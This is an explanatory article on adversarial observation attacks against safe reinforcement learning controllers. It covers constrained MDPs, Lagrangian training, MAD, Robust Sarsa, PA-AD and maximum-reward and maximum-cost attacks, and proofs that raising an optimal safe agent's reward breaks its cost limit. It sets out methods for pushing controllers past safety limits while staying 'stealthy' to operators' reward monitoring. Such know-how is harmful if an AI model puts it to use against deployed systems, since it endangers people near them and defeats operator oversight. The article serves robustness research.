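# Observation attacks on safe reinforcement learning agents, and how they differ from attacks on standard agents

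## What is a safe reinforcement learning agent, and what does an observation attack change?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that maximize the total of a numerical signal, the reward. A standard agent learns from reward alone. A safe agent also receives a cost signal, which counts violations of a safety rule. It is trained to maximize reward while keeping its expected total cost at or below a fixed limit. Robots and self-driving cars are the usual examples, though most of the research takes place in simulation.

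Safe and standard agents both act on observations, such as camera images, position readings and wheel speeds. An observation attack slightly alters these observations without changing the world itself, so that the agent's own decision rule produces the harm. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) describes the observation channel as an entry point for attackers, and cites earlier findings that a controller which behaves safely in ordinary tests can break its safety constraints under attack with no loss of reward.

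### A car with a reward and a cost

Suppose a reinforcement learning agent drives a car on a straight road. At each time step, the car is in a state s, which consists of its position across the lane, its heading and its speed. The agent takes an action a, which sets the steering and throttle, and the car moves to a next state s′ with probability p(s′|s,a). The agent's policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of taking action a in state s, and in current systems a neural network computes it. At each step, the agent earns a reward r for the distance the car covers and incurs a cost c of 1 if the car is outside its lane.

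To compare policies, we add up the rewards from a whole drive, giving later rewards less weight. With a discount factor γ slightly below 1, the discounted return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and V_r(π) is the average return over the drives that policy π produces. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022), which began the study of these attacks on safe agents, sets γ to 0.995, so a reward 200 steps ahead counts about 37 per cent as much as the same reward now. V_c(π) is the same average, calculated with costs instead of rewards.

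A value function gives the same average from a particular starting state, and Q(s,a) gives it for taking a particular first action in that state and following the policy afterward. A critic is a learned estimate of Q, and there can be one for reward and one for cost. When the car is close to the right-hand edge of its lane, a good cost critic assigns a high number to steering right and a low one to steering left, although neither action has incurred any cost yet.

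States, actions, transition probabilities, reward, discount and a distribution of starting states make up a Markov decision process, the usual formal model of a reinforcement learning task. A cost function and a cost limit κ turn it into a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), and the task becomes:

maximise V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ κ.

Car-Run, one of the simulations Liu and colleagues used, resembles the car on the road. Its reward at each step is how much closer the car has moved to a distant target since the last step. Its cost is 1 if the car is beyond a side boundary, plus 1 if it exceeds a speed limit. Each drive lasts 200 steps, and κ is 5.

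The limit applies to the average, so a single drive may exceed it. Ignoring discounting, a car that stays in its lane on 95 drives out of 100 and spends 100 steps outside it on each of the other five has an average cost of 5, so it counts as safe under a limit of 5. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, mention stricter constraints that limit the probability of a high total or the average of the worst outcomes, but the common choice is to limit the expected total, and Liu and colleagues do so too.

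### Why the cost stays apart from the reward

An engineer could train a standard agent without the second signal by subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward, but the penalty may be too small to prevent unsafe behavior. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which introduced a set of simulated tasks for safe agents, gives the example of a car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the engineer fixes the fine in advance and the pay per trip is high enough, reckless driving is profitable. In constrained training, the engineer instead fixes the acceptable collision rate, and training adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate.

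Ray and colleagues point out that no formula converts a desired level of safety into the right penalty before training. The designer finds out only afterwards whether the penalty was too small, which produces an unsafe agent, or too large, which may produce one that learns nothing. A fixed penalty also does nothing to keep the agent within the limit while it is learning. Liu and colleagues add the practical reason that separate numbers for safety and performance let an operator monitor each one and change the limit without redesigning the reward.

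There is also a mathematical reason why a penalty in the reward can't always replace a cost limit, which *ReLOAD* (2023) calls the "scalarization fallacy". A task with a single reward always has an optimal policy that involves no randomness, whereas in some CMDPs every optimal policy must randomise. Suppose the car comes to a fork where the fast road brings a reward of 10 and a cost of 10, the slow road brings a reward of 4 and no cost, and the limit is 5. The best policy takes the fast road half the time, for an average reward of 7 at an average cost of 5. Now replace the limit with a penalty of λ per unit of cost, so that the fast road scores 10 − 10λ and the slow road 4. The fast road is better when λ is below 0.6, and the slow road is better when λ is above it. At 0.6 the two roads and every mixture of them tie, so no penalty makes the half-and-half policy the only optimal one. *State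 Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives another example, in which no linear combination of rewards yields the optimal policy.

This is consistent with the 2019 paper *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*. Its result implies that, with a well-chosen penalty, the penalized problem has the same best achievable value as the constrained one, but it doesn't concern the policy that achieves that value. At λ = 0.6, each road scores 4. Adding back 0.6 for each of the 5 units of cost that the limit allows gives 7, which is the reward of the best mixture. A penalty is therefore useful for searching, provided that training can keep adjusting it.

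### Lagrangian training

The most common way to train a safe agent does just that. It makes the fine a variable, the Lagrange multiplier λ, and works on the combined objective

V_r(π) − λ(V_c(π) − κ).

Training alternates between improving the policy for the current λ and setting λ to max(0, λ + η(V_c(π) − κ)), where η is a small step size. For example, if the limit κ is 5, η is 0.01 and the car's average cost is 25, λ rises by 0.2, and leaving the lane weighs more heavily in the next policy update. Once the average cost drops to 3, λ falls by 0.02 per round, and speed regains some weight.

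The rule tends to overshoot. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, traced the problem to λ accumulating past violations. λ keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost returns to the limit, and both then oscillate. Their remedy, taken from control engineering, adds one term for the current size of the violation and another for how fast the cost is changing, which damps the oscillation. Liu and colleagues trained their main set of agents with this version, combined with PPO, a widely used algorithm for improving neural-network policies. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats both update rules as special cases of a more general controller and reports less oscillation.

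None of these rules strictly enforces the limit. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) reports 2,480 training runs on eight simulated tasks. On one navigation task with a limit of 25, the average cost at the end of training was 25.5 with the simple update, 30.8 with the damped one and 25.5 with a multiplier fixed at the best value found. On other tasks the cost ended well below the limit. Costs varied enough between runs that a method whose average was within the limit could still produce individual agents that exceeded it.

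So a safe agent may have little or no margin even before anyone attacks it. The multiplier also adjusts the penalty only during training. A deployed car runs a fixed policy, which does not change if its cost starts to rise.

### What the attacker changes

The formal description of the attack predates its use on safe agents. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the state-adversarial Markov decision process, which adds to the ordinary model an attacker ν and, for each state s, a perturbation set B(s) of false observations that the attacker may use there. Liu and colleagues extended this model to CMDPs.

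At each time step, the environment is in state s, and the attacker replaces the agent's observation with a false one, ν(s), from the perturbation set. The agent treats ν(s) as the true state and draws its action from π(·|ν(s)). The reward, the cost and the next state depend on that action and the true state s.

The perturbation set usually contains every observation within distance ε of the true state. Under the most common measure of distance, the attacker can shift every coordinate of the observation at once, each by at most ε. Liu and colleagues allowed 0.05 for simulated cars and 0.025 for simulated drones and four-legged robots. For Atari games, Zhang and colleagues allowed 1/255 of a pixel's range, or one level of brightness.

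The effects of small shifts in the observations can accumulate because the agent keeps acting on them. Suppose the policy holds the car 20 centimetres inside the right-hand edge of its lane, and the attacker adds 25 centimetres to every reading of that distance. The car appears to be 45 centimetres inside, so the policy steers right, as it was trained to, until the reading is back to 20. By then the car is 5 centimetres outside the lane, where it stays, incurring cost at every step.

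### The attacked policy is another policy of the same task

Fix the attacker, and write π∘ν for the behaviour that results, with (π∘ν)(a|s) = π(a|ν(s)). This attacked policy assigns action probabilities to every true state, which is all that a policy has to do. It is therefore an ordinary policy of the original CMDP, with the same road, reward, cost and limit. Zhang and colleagues use this merging of agent and attacker to show that the standard recursive equation for values still holds:

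V(s) = Σₐ π(a|ν(s)) Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) [f(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)].

Here f is the reward, and Liu and colleagues use the same equation with f as the cost. The false observation affects only the choice of action. The attacked car's expected future reward or cost at s is therefore not the same as an unattacked car's at ν(s). If the car is 5 centimetres outside its lane but observes that it is 20 centimetres inside, it still moves from its true position.

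Much of the theory of attacks on safe agents rests on this fact. Anything true of every policy of a CMDP is also true of every attacked policy, so an attacker cannot raise reward or cost above the maximum that policies in the original task can achieve. The attacker's options are much narrower than the full set of policies, because in each state it can only choose among the policy's existing responses to observations within ε of the true one. If a car steered the same way whatever its readings, an attacker could not change its steering by altering them.

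Zhang and colleagues illustrate the point with a three-state toy task. The policy that is optimal without an attacker receives no reward once an attacker misreports the states, while a policy that acts at random still receives the same reward as before.

The equivalence holds only if the attacker is fixed. If the attacker adapts to whichever policy it faces, Zhang and colleagues prove that, among policies that respond only to the current observation, sometimes none is best in every state. Measuring what a given attacker does to a finished agent is therefore a routine calculation in principle, but finding an agent that holds up against every attacker is harder.

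### The usual threat model

Most work in this area assumes that the attack happens after training, when the policy's parameters are frozen. It also assumes that the attacker can change the agent's observations at every step, but only within the perturbation set, and cannot alter the agent's parameters, override its actions or push the car. Zhang and colleagues further assume that the false observation depends only on the current state and that the attacker's rule for choosing it never changes. They leave attackers with memory to later work.

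Against a standard agent, the attacker aims to lower reward, either directly or, as in Zhang and colleagues' maximum action difference (MAD) attack, by changing the agent's actions as much as possible. In *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (2022), the attacker succeeds if a sequence of bounded perturbations can bring the system into an unsafe state even once. A CMDP instead limits the expected total cost. With an allowance of five, for example, a single step over the lane marking would be a successful attack under the 2022 paper's criterion but would use up only one unit of the CMDP's allowance.

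False observations can also occur without an attacker. Liu and colleagues name sensor noise and mistakes in the perception software as natural sources, and Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car that hits a wall because its GPS position is slightly off. Ordinary errors will seldom line up in the most harmful direction, so a deliberate attack is a pessimistic test of how well an agent tolerates them. If an attack succeeds, errors of that size can cause the harm, but a failed attack is less conclusive because a stronger one may exist.

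Observation attacks differ from changes to the dynamics, such as a heavier car whose readings are still correct. They also differ from backdoors like those in *PNAct* (2025), which an attacker plants during training and later activates with a trigger.

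## Why do attacks built for standard agents often leave a safe agent safe?

An attack on a standard agent succeeds if it lowers the agent's reward. On a safe agent, the same attack can greatly lower reward without causing a safety violation. Suppose false readings make a car stop in its lane. The car no longer earns reward for distance, but it incurs no cost because it hasn't left the lane. Liu and colleagues therefore score an attack on a safe agent by its effects on both cost and reward.

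### Effectiveness and reward stealthiness

The effectiveness of an attacker ν against a policy π is the rise in expected cost:

J_E(ν, π) = V_c(π∘ν) − V_c(π).

Reward stealthiness is the same difference for reward:

J_S(ν, π) = V_r(π∘ν) − V_r(π).

An attack is effective if J_E is above zero, and stealthy if J_S is zero or more.

An attack can be effective without making the agent unsafe when effectiveness is measured as the rise in average cost. If the limit is 5 and an attack raises an agent's average cost from 0.2 to 3, its effectiveness is 2.8 but the agent is still within the limit. An agent whose cost was already 5 would exceed the limit with any rise, so the effectiveness figure means little without the cost before the attack. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jiang, Liu and Kong, 2026) instead counts an attack as effective only if the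 system breaks its safety rule at some point in the run.

Total cost can also mislead when an attack shortens the run, as *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* warns. It is the violation rate per step times the number of steps. A robot that breaks the rule on 10 per cent of 300 steps has a cost of 30. If an attack makes it break the rule on half its steps but it falls over after 20 steps, the cost is only 10.

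Reward matters to the attacker because an operator can monitor it. Liu and colleagues point out that sensors usually report speed, acceleration and distance to the goal continuously, whereas a safety signal is often a yes-or-no event, such as a collision, that gives no warning. A sharp fall in performance may be the only early sign of an attack.

Liu and colleagues use a one-sided definition of stealth, so an attack that raises reward counts as stealthy however large the rise. They argue that operators set a minimum for performance but seldom a maximum. A car that hasn't reached its destination in the expected time looks faulty, while one that arrives early probably doesn't, and it is hard to say how early is too early. A two-sided definition would require the attack to keep reward close to its usual level. They accept that this test is stricter but leave it to later work, partly because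 fewer attacks would pass it and partly because the attacker's problem would be harder to formulate.

The case for the one-sided version is weaker where performance has an obvious ceiling. In Car-Run, reward is nearly the same as speed, and the task has a speed limit, so an operator with an independent speedometer could notice that the car was going too fast. Jiang and colleagues assume that the operator has no such instrument. Their monitor calculates progress towards the goal from the same false observations that the policy receives, and they count an attack as stealthy if it doesn't reduce this apparent progress.

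### Lowering reward through a critic

The most direct attack on a standard agent uses a reward critic, Q_r(s,a), to find the false observation that leads to the worst action. The true state s stays fixed, and the attacker looks for the s̃ in the perturbation set that minimises Q_r(s, π(s̃)). The search goes as follows:

1. Start with s̃ equal to the true state and compute the policy's action.
2. Calculate how the critic's prediction changes with the action, and how the action changes with the observation. Together these give the direction in which to shift s̃.
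3. Take a small step in the direction that lowers predicted reward. If the step leaves the perturbation set, move s̃ back to the nearest point inside it.
4. Repeat a set number of times, then give the result to the agent.

An earlier version of the attack used the false observation as both the critic's state and the policy's input, Q_r(s̃, π(s̃)), which calculates the value of really being at s̃. Zhang and colleagues corrected this flaw by using the true state in the critic and the false observation only in the policy, and the attack worked better.

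Even the corrected attack depends on the quality of its critic. If the critic's predictions are poor, or change sharply with tiny changes in the action, the search goes in the wrong direction. Some popular training methods, such as PPO, learn a value function V(s) instead of Q_r. Searching for the observation with the lowest V repeats the mistake of treating the car as if it had moved.

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose the Robust Sarsa attack, which trains a new critic for the finished policy. The attacker watches the agent act and fits Q(s,a) to the reward at each step plus the critic's discounted prediction for the next step. The training also penalizes predictions that change sharply when the action changes slightly. The attacker then runs the same search with this critic.

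### Changing the action as much as possible

The maximum action difference (MAD) attack needs no critic. It picks the false observation for which the policy's action distribution differs most from the one it would have used, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

ν_MAD(s) = the s̃ in B(s) that maximises D_KL(π(·|s) ‖ π(·|s̃)).

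Many continuous control policies are Gaussian: the network outputs a mean action μ(s), and the agent draws its action from a bell curve around that mean. If the variance σ² is the same in every state, the divergence for a single action reduces to

(μ(s) − μ(s̃))² / 2σ².

With several actions, such as steering and throttle, each squared difference is divided by that action's variance, and the results are added. So for such a policy, MAD maximises a scaled squared distance between two mean actions.

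The divergence squares the change in the mean action, so it is the same whichever direction the mean moves. Suppose a car is close to the right-hand edge of its lane and its policy would steer straight ahead, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. If one false observation moves the mean 0.2 to the left and another moves it 0.2 to the right, the divergence is 0.04/0.02 = 2 in both cases, although only the turn to the right takes the car out of its lane.

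Where left and right are equally good, random noise in the search can determine which way the car turns. The search starts at s̃ = s, where the divergence is at its minimum of zero. The gradient there is also zero, so an ordinary gradient search would never move. Zhang and colleagues therefore add random noise to each step.

Their reason for measuring change in the action comes from a theorem. For a fixed policy, the loss of value that the strongest attacker can cause in any state is at most

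α × the largest total variation distance between π(·|s) and π(·|s̃).

Total variation distance runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no overlap. The constant α is 2[1 + γ/(1−γ)²] times the largest possible reward in a single step. An attack that barely changes the agent's actions therefore can't do much damage. The bound is loose, however. With γ at 0.99, α is about 19,800 times the largest reward, but two policies' values can differ by at most 200 times that reward, so the theorem is useful only when the distance is below about 0.01.

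The theorem does not require the signal to be a reward, so it limits a rise in cost in the same way. A large change of action is necessary for either a large loss of reward or a large rise in cost, but it guarantees neither.

### Attackers that learn to plan

These attacks choose each false observation separately. A critic for the unattacked policy predicts what happens if the agent acts on one false observation and sees true observations afterward, while MAD does not consider consequences. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) calls such attacks myopic. They may keep an agent from its best action at every step and still miss a sequence of actions that would lead it into a trap.

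A learned attacker can find such sequences because it is itself a reinforcement learning agent. In an earlier method called SA-RL, the attacker's action is to choose a false observation, and its reward is the negative of the victim's reward. With enough training, this method finds the attack that lowers the victim's total reward the most. But training is hard when observations are large, because the attacker must learn to output a whole observation, such as a camera image, at every step.

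PA-AD (Policy Adversarial Actor Director), a method from Sun and colleagues, has two parts. A learned "director" takes the true state as input and outputs a direction in which to change the victim's behaviour, such as making one action more likely at the expense of the others. An "actor", which involves no learning, then searches the perturbation set for the false observation that moves the policy furthest in that direction. After the victim acts, the director updates using the negative of the victim's reward.

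This makes the problem much smaller because the director deals only with actions, and an Atari game may have 18 possible actions but thousands of pixels. Sun and colleagues prove that some optimal attack always pushes to the limit, so the director loses nothing by having the actor do the same. But the actor needs access to the victim's policy, which SA-RL does not require.

These attacks quickly became better at reducing reward. Zhang and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot that earned about 3,170 without attack. An attack using an ordinary learned critic reduced that to 1,800, MAD to 1,500 and Robust Sarsa to 780. Sun and colleagues attacked a four-legged robot that normally earned 5,687. Its reward fell to 1,759 under MAD, 268 under Robust Sarsa, −872 under SA-RL and −2,580 under PA-AD. In the Atari game Pong, PA-AD lowered an agent's score from a perfect 21 to the worst possible,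 −21, by altering each pixel by at most 0.02 per cent of its range.

All these results are for standard agents, and none includes a safety cost. The attackers' objectives have changed less than their methods. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that newer diffusion-based defences can withstand older, bounded attacks even when ε is large, but it still defines the attacker's aim as minimising long-term reward. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attacker who maximises the shift in the victim's policy, which is the idea behind MAD.

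### Why the same attacks misfire on a safe agent

MAD works on a standard agent because, if the agent's policy is optimal, no other action has a higher Q_r than the one it takes, so any change of action either lowers reward or leaves it the same. The attacker doesn't need to know which change is harmful. Trained networks are not perfectly optimal, but a large departure from the action a good one would take is usually a mistake.

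A safe agent balances reward against cost. Ideally, Lagrangian training teaches it to choose the actions that maximize Q_r − λQ_c, where Q_r and Q_c are the expected future reward and cost, and λ is the penalty per unit of cost. Changing an action can lower this combined score by reducing reward or by adding cost, but only added cost can push the agent over its cost limit.

A one-step task is enough to show the difference. A car has four actions and a cost limit κ of 5.

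| Action | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0 | 0 |
| Slow | 4 | 0 |
| Fast | 10 | 20 |
| Swerve | 1 | 40 |

Driving slowly earns more reward than braking and is just as safe. It also earns more reward than swerving, at a lower cost, so the car should only drive slowly or fast. If it drives fast with probability p, its expected cost is 20p, which keeps within the limit of 5 as long as p is at most 0.25. The best policy is therefore to drive slowly 75 per cent of the time and fast 25 per cent, for an expected reward of 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 10 = 5.5 and an expected cost of exactly 5.

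Suppose the attacker can choose among three false observations. The car only receives them when it is attacked, so training has never corrected its responses to them. One makes the car brake, one makes it drive fast and one makes it swerve.

The reward-minimising attack compares rewards of 0, 10 and 1 and picks brake. The car's reward falls from 5.5 to 0 and its cost falls from 5 to 0, so the attack's effectiveness is −5. The attack has made the car useless but safer. A better critic or a learned attacker would still pick brake, because the objective is to minimise reward and brake has the lowest reward.

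MAD scores braking and swerving equally. The normal policy never takes either action, so both are a complete change of behaviour, with a total variation distance of 1. Driving fast is a smaller change, at 0.75, because the car already does it a quarter of the time. The KL divergence from the attacked distribution to the normal one, which is the order Liu and colleagues use, gives the same ranking. It is infinite for braking and swerving, and ln 4, about 1.4, for driving fast. A real network gives every action some small probability, so the infinities would become large numbers, which would be equal if the normal policy gave braking and swerving the same probability. When the two actions tie, whether MAD brings the cost to 0 or to 40 depends on how the search breaks the tie.

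If swerving damaged the car, its reward would be −5 instead of 1. The agent would still swerve only when deceived, and the best policy and every cost would stay the same. But swerving would now have the lowest reward of any action that the attack can induce, so the reward-minimising attack would induce it, and the expected cost would rise from 5 to 40.

*TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) argues that robustness methods for standard agents do not carry over directly to safe agents because reward and safety inherently conflict. Both versions of the example contain this conflict, since fast always earns more reward and incurs more cost than slow. However, the conflict concerns high-reward actions, and a reward-minimising attack steers the agent towards low-reward ones. Whether the attack is dangerous depends on the cost of the lowest-reward behaviour it can induce.

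The same explanation can apply to the tasks used by Liu and colleagues. In the Run tasks, slowing the robot reduces both its reward and its cost for speeding. A robot that drifts over a side boundary incurs cost but can still make progress, while one that stops or turns back earns less reward.

In the Circle tasks, an attack that lowers reward may or may not make the agent unsafe, because reward is highest on a circle that lies partly outside the safe region. Pushing the robot inwards lowers reward but keeps the robot safe, while pushing it too far outwards can both lower reward and raise cost.

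Average cost stayed under the limit in all four tasks where Liu and colleagues tried a reward-minimising attack. MAD was less predictable, as expected from the example, and pushed their ordinary safe agents over the limit in three of six tasks.

### Attacking only where cost is likely

MAD has a further weakness in tasks that last longer than one step, because it attacks all the time. Liu and colleagues suggest that the resulting loss of reward may keep the agent away from risky places. For example, a car may have to be moving fast and close to the edge before a wrong turn can hurt it, and constant wrong turns may stop it from ever getting there.

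Their adaptive MAD attack waits. It uses the cost value function V_c(s), the predicted future cost from state s, and a threshold ξ:

ν_AMAD(s) = ν_MAD(s) if V_c(s) ≥ ξ, and s otherwise.

The attacker uses MAD to alter the agent's observation only when V_c, the state's predicted cost, is above a threshold. Otherwise, the agent receives the true observation and acts as it was trained to. To set the threshold, the attacker calculates V_c for a batch of states and takes a percentile. In the main experiments, this limited the attack to the 10% of states with the highest predicted cost.

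A policy's expected cost depends on how often the agent visits each state and how likely a violation is on the next step. Changing the action in a state far from danger adds little to this cost, but a single wrong action near the safety boundary may be enough to cause a violation. The attack also leaves reward unchanged most of the time, which should make it harder to notice.

Adaptive MAD improves the timing of the attack, but its choice of action still ignores whether the action is unsafe. When the car is near the right-hand edge, the attack scores a hard left turn as highly as a hard right turn. The four-action task has only one state, so once the attack is switched on, it is identical to plain MAD.

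The percentile can also be a problem because some states always have the highest predicted cost, even if the agent is so cautious that none of them is dangerous. The attacker also needs a cost critic, which plain MAD does not require. Liu and colleagues call the adaptive version more effective than plain MAD, but against their ordinary safe agents it caused the higher cost in only three of the six tasks.

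### A formal argument and its limits

Jiang and colleagues try to prove that attacks on reward are poorly suited to making an agent break a safety rule. They study agents that learn from a specification in signal temporal logic, a formal language for rules about how a system behaves over time. Each rule has a robustness value, which is positive when the system satisfies the rule and negative when it doesn't. The size of the value is the margin by which the system satisfies or breaks the rule. For "come within 2 metres of the destination", robustness is 2 minus the distance to the destination. For "stay more than 1 metre from the centre of the obstacle", it is the distance to the centre minus 1.

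"Eventually" takes the best value so far, "always" takes the worst, and "and" takes the smaller of two values. A task of the form "eventually reach the goal, and always stay safe" therefore has the robustness

ρ = min(A, B),

where A is the best goal value so far and B is the worst safety value so far. The agent's reward at each step is ρ, so it has no separate cost signal.

Suppose the agent has been safe so far but has not yet reached the goal. Then B is positive and A is negative, so ρ = A. Jiang and colleagues conclude that an attacker who minimises reward is minimising A, and so hinders the agent's progress without directly threatening its safety. They derive two theorems from this. The first is that a reward-decreasing attack cannot guarantee a safety violation, and the second is that an attack aimed at the safety rule itself, as theirs is, breaks the rule more effectively.

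The claim about guarantees is sound but modest, since a single case in which the attack fails, such as the car that brakes, is enough to prove it.

The comparison between attacks is harder to establish, and the proof has a gap. It starts from the fact that A is smaller than B before the attack, then minimises A as though the attack could not reverse that order. Whether the attack can reverse it depends on distances. If the car is 30 metres from its destination, A is 2 − 30 = −28. B can never fall below −1, its value at the centre of the obstacle. A crash would therefore leave ρ at −28 and gain the attacker nothing, so in this situation the argument holds even more strongly than the proof shows.

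At 2.2 metres from the destination, A is only −0.2, and driving into the centre of the obstacle would lower ρ from −0.2 to −1. An attacker seeking the lowest reward would cause the crash if the perturbation set allowed it, even though the car satisfies both of the proof's assumptions.

The assumptions also exclude what happens after the car reaches its goal. A is the best value so far, so it then stays positive whatever the car does next. From then on, only a smaller safety margin can lower ρ, so minimising reward becomes an attack on safety. The main experiments of Jiang and colleagues don't cover this stage, because each run ends at the goal or at the first violation.

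Their Cart-Pole experiment shows what can happen when an attacker has that opportunity. A controller has to balance a pole on a moving cart for five seconds without letting the cart move too far from the centre or the pole tilt too much. The pole must also become almost vertical within the first two seconds and stay that way for one second. Because the pole starts upright, the controller can meet this second requirement early, and afterwards only a drifting cart or a tilting pole can reduce robustness much.

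Jiang and colleagues report that reward and safety are positively correlated in Cart-Pole, and that lowering reward directly causes failure. With ε at 0.03, the controller met the full specification in none of the runs under a learned reward-minimising attack, compared with 54 per cent under their own safety attack and 66 per cent under MAD. They chose Cart-Pole as a task outside the form their theorems cover, so the result doesn't contradict the theorems, but it does rule out a general claim that attacks on reward are poor at causing safety failures.

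Jiang and colleagues expect attacks on reward to be more dangerous for agents with a separate cost signal. They reason that Lagrangian training maximises r − λc, so an attacker can lower this objective by raising cost. Their results support this on PointGoal, a navigation task, where standard attacks generally caused these agents to break the safety rule more often than agents trained on a temporal-logic specification. They found no consistent difference on a second task, CarCircle.

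This is consistent with the result of Liu and colleagues, whose reward-minimising attack left agents of the same type within their limit, because the two groups consider different quantities. Liu and colleagues treat reward and cost separately, and their attack lowers reward alone. In the four-action task with its original rewards, slow and fast tie when λ is 0.3, the penalty that corresponds to the best policy. The combined scores are then 0 for brake, 4 for slow, 4 for fast and 1 − 0.3 × 40 = −11 for swerve. An attacker who minimises reward alone picks brake, which has a cost of 0. An attacker who minimises the combined score picks swerve, which has a cost of 40, but must know something about cost to do so.

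## Why can raising an agent's reward make it unsafe?

In the four-action task, the reward-minimising attack made the car brake, which left it safe. A reward-maximising attacker would instead pick the false observation that makes the car drive fast. The car's reward would then rise from 5.5 to 10 and its cost from 5 to 20, four times the limit, even though this attacker knows nothing about cost. Liu and colleagues prove that, for any agent with the best policy its cost limit allows, an attack that raises the agent's reward also takes it over the limit.

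### Feasible, optimal and tempting policies

In the proof, a policy is feasible if its expected cost is within the limit, V_c(π) ≤ κ. An optimal policy, π*, has the highest expected reward of any feasible policy. A policy is tempting if it has a higher expected reward than π*, V_r(π) > V_r(π*), and a problem is tempting if it has at least one tempting policy.

In the four-action task, with a cost limit of 5, always driving slowly earns a reward of 4 at no cost, so it is feasible. The optimal policy drives fast a quarter of the time and earns 5.5. Driving fast half the time and slowly the other half costs 10 but earns 7, more than the optimal policy, so it is tempting. Always swerving costs 40 and earns only 1, so it is neither feasible nor tempting.

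*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* contains a more natural example. An agent on a grid must cross one of two bridges to reach a goal, and it loses one unit of reward for every step it spends away from the goal. The shortest path uses the unsafe bridge, which the constraint requires the agent to avoid with 99 per cent probability. The tempting policies save steps by crossing that bridge more often than the constraint allows.

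Whether a problem is tempting depends on the limit κ. If κ were 20 in the four-action task, the car could always drive fast, and no policy would earn more than the best feasible one. Liu and colleagues point out that a designer who cares about safety only after training could then ignore the cost signal and train a standard agent. That is nearly right, but if two routes earn the same top reward and only one is safe, a standard agent may learn the unsafe one.

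They also mistakenly say that a problem cannot be tempting if κ is above the highest cost of a single step, because every policy would then be feasible. But κ limits the total cost, so every policy is feasible only if κ is at least the highest possible total, which can be 200 times the highest cost per step when γ is 0.995. In Car-Run, for example, the highest cost per step is 2 and the cost limit is 5, yet a car that speeds for half the drive goes far over that limit.

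### Every tempting policy breaks the limit

Every tempting policy has an expected cost above the limit κ. A tempting policy earns more than π*, which earns the most of all policies whose expected cost is within the limit, so it can't be one of them. This is Lemma 1 of Liu and colleagues, and it follows from the definitions alone. Reward and cost don't have to rise together in general, as swerving shows.

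The consequence for attacks, their Proposition 1, takes one more fact. As Zhang and colleagues observed, a fixed policy and a fixed attacker merge into a single policy of the original task. The argument then runs as follows:

1. An attacker ν raises the optimal agent's reward, so V_r(π*∘ν) > V_r(π*).
2. The attacked policy π*∘ν is a policy of the same task and earns more than π*, so it is tempting.
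3. By Lemma 1, V_c(π*∘ν) > κ.
4. The agent's cost was at most κ before the attack, so the attack has raised it.

The attack is therefore effective and, in the one-sided sense, stealthy. Liu and colleagues state the result for the maximum-reward attack, which picks false observations to maximize expected reward, but the proof works for any ν, however the attacker found it. A faulty sensor that happened to raise the optimal agent's reward would also make the agent exceed the limit.

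A rise in reward is enough to show that an optimal agent has violated its safety constraint, but an agent can also become unsafe while earning less. For example, an attack that makes the car swerve lowers its reward to 1 and raises its cost to 40.

Proposition 1 also weakens the argument for one-sided stealth, which assumes that it is hard to set a maximum for performance. For a safe agent, V_r(π*) is that maximum, because any agent whose expected reward is above this level has an expected cost above the limit. An operator who knew V_r(π*) could treat a reward above this level as a warning, provided that the reward readings were genuine.

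The same attack cannot raise the expected reward of an optimal standard agent, because no policy in the task, including the attacked one, does better. A car trained on reward alone in the four-action task always drives fast and earns 10. An attacker seeking the highest reward, and able to make the car brake, drive fast or swerve, would still make it drive fast. A trained standard agent makes some mistakes, so a maximum-reward attack might correct a few of them.

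Unlike a standard agent, a safe agent has to give up some reward to stay within its safety limit. In the four-action task, the best reward overall is 10 and the best within the limit is 5.5, so the agent gives up 4.5. An attacker can get the agent to collect that reward by making it act as though there were no limit.

### Why the optimal policy spends its whole allowance

Liu and colleagues prove in Lemma 2 that, in a tempting problem, the optimal policy's expected cost before any attack is exactly κ, the safety limit. Any attack that raises this cost at all therefore makes the agent unsafe. This motivates their maximum-cost attack, which picks false observations to raise expected cost as far as possible.

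The proof mixes two policies. Suppose that π* had an expected cost below κ, and let π′ be a tempting policy, whose cost is above κ by Lemma 1. At the start of each drive, the car tosses a biased coin. With probability α it follows π′ for the whole drive, and otherwise it follows π*. Choose

α = (κ − V_c(π*)) / (V_c(π′) − V_c(π*)),

which lies between 0 and 1. The mixture's expected cost is then exactly κ, so it is feasible. Its expected reward is

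V_r(π*) + α(V_r(π′) − V_r(π*)),

which is higher than V_r(π*) because π′ is tempting. So a feasible policy earns more than π*, which contradicts the assumption that π* was optimal.

For example, suppose someone proposed always driving slowly as the optimal policy for the four-action task. That policy has a cost of 0, and always driving fast has a cost of 20, so α = 5/20 = 0.25. The mixture drives fast on a quarter of its drives. Its cost is 5 and its reward is 5.5, which is higher than the proposed policy's reward of 4.

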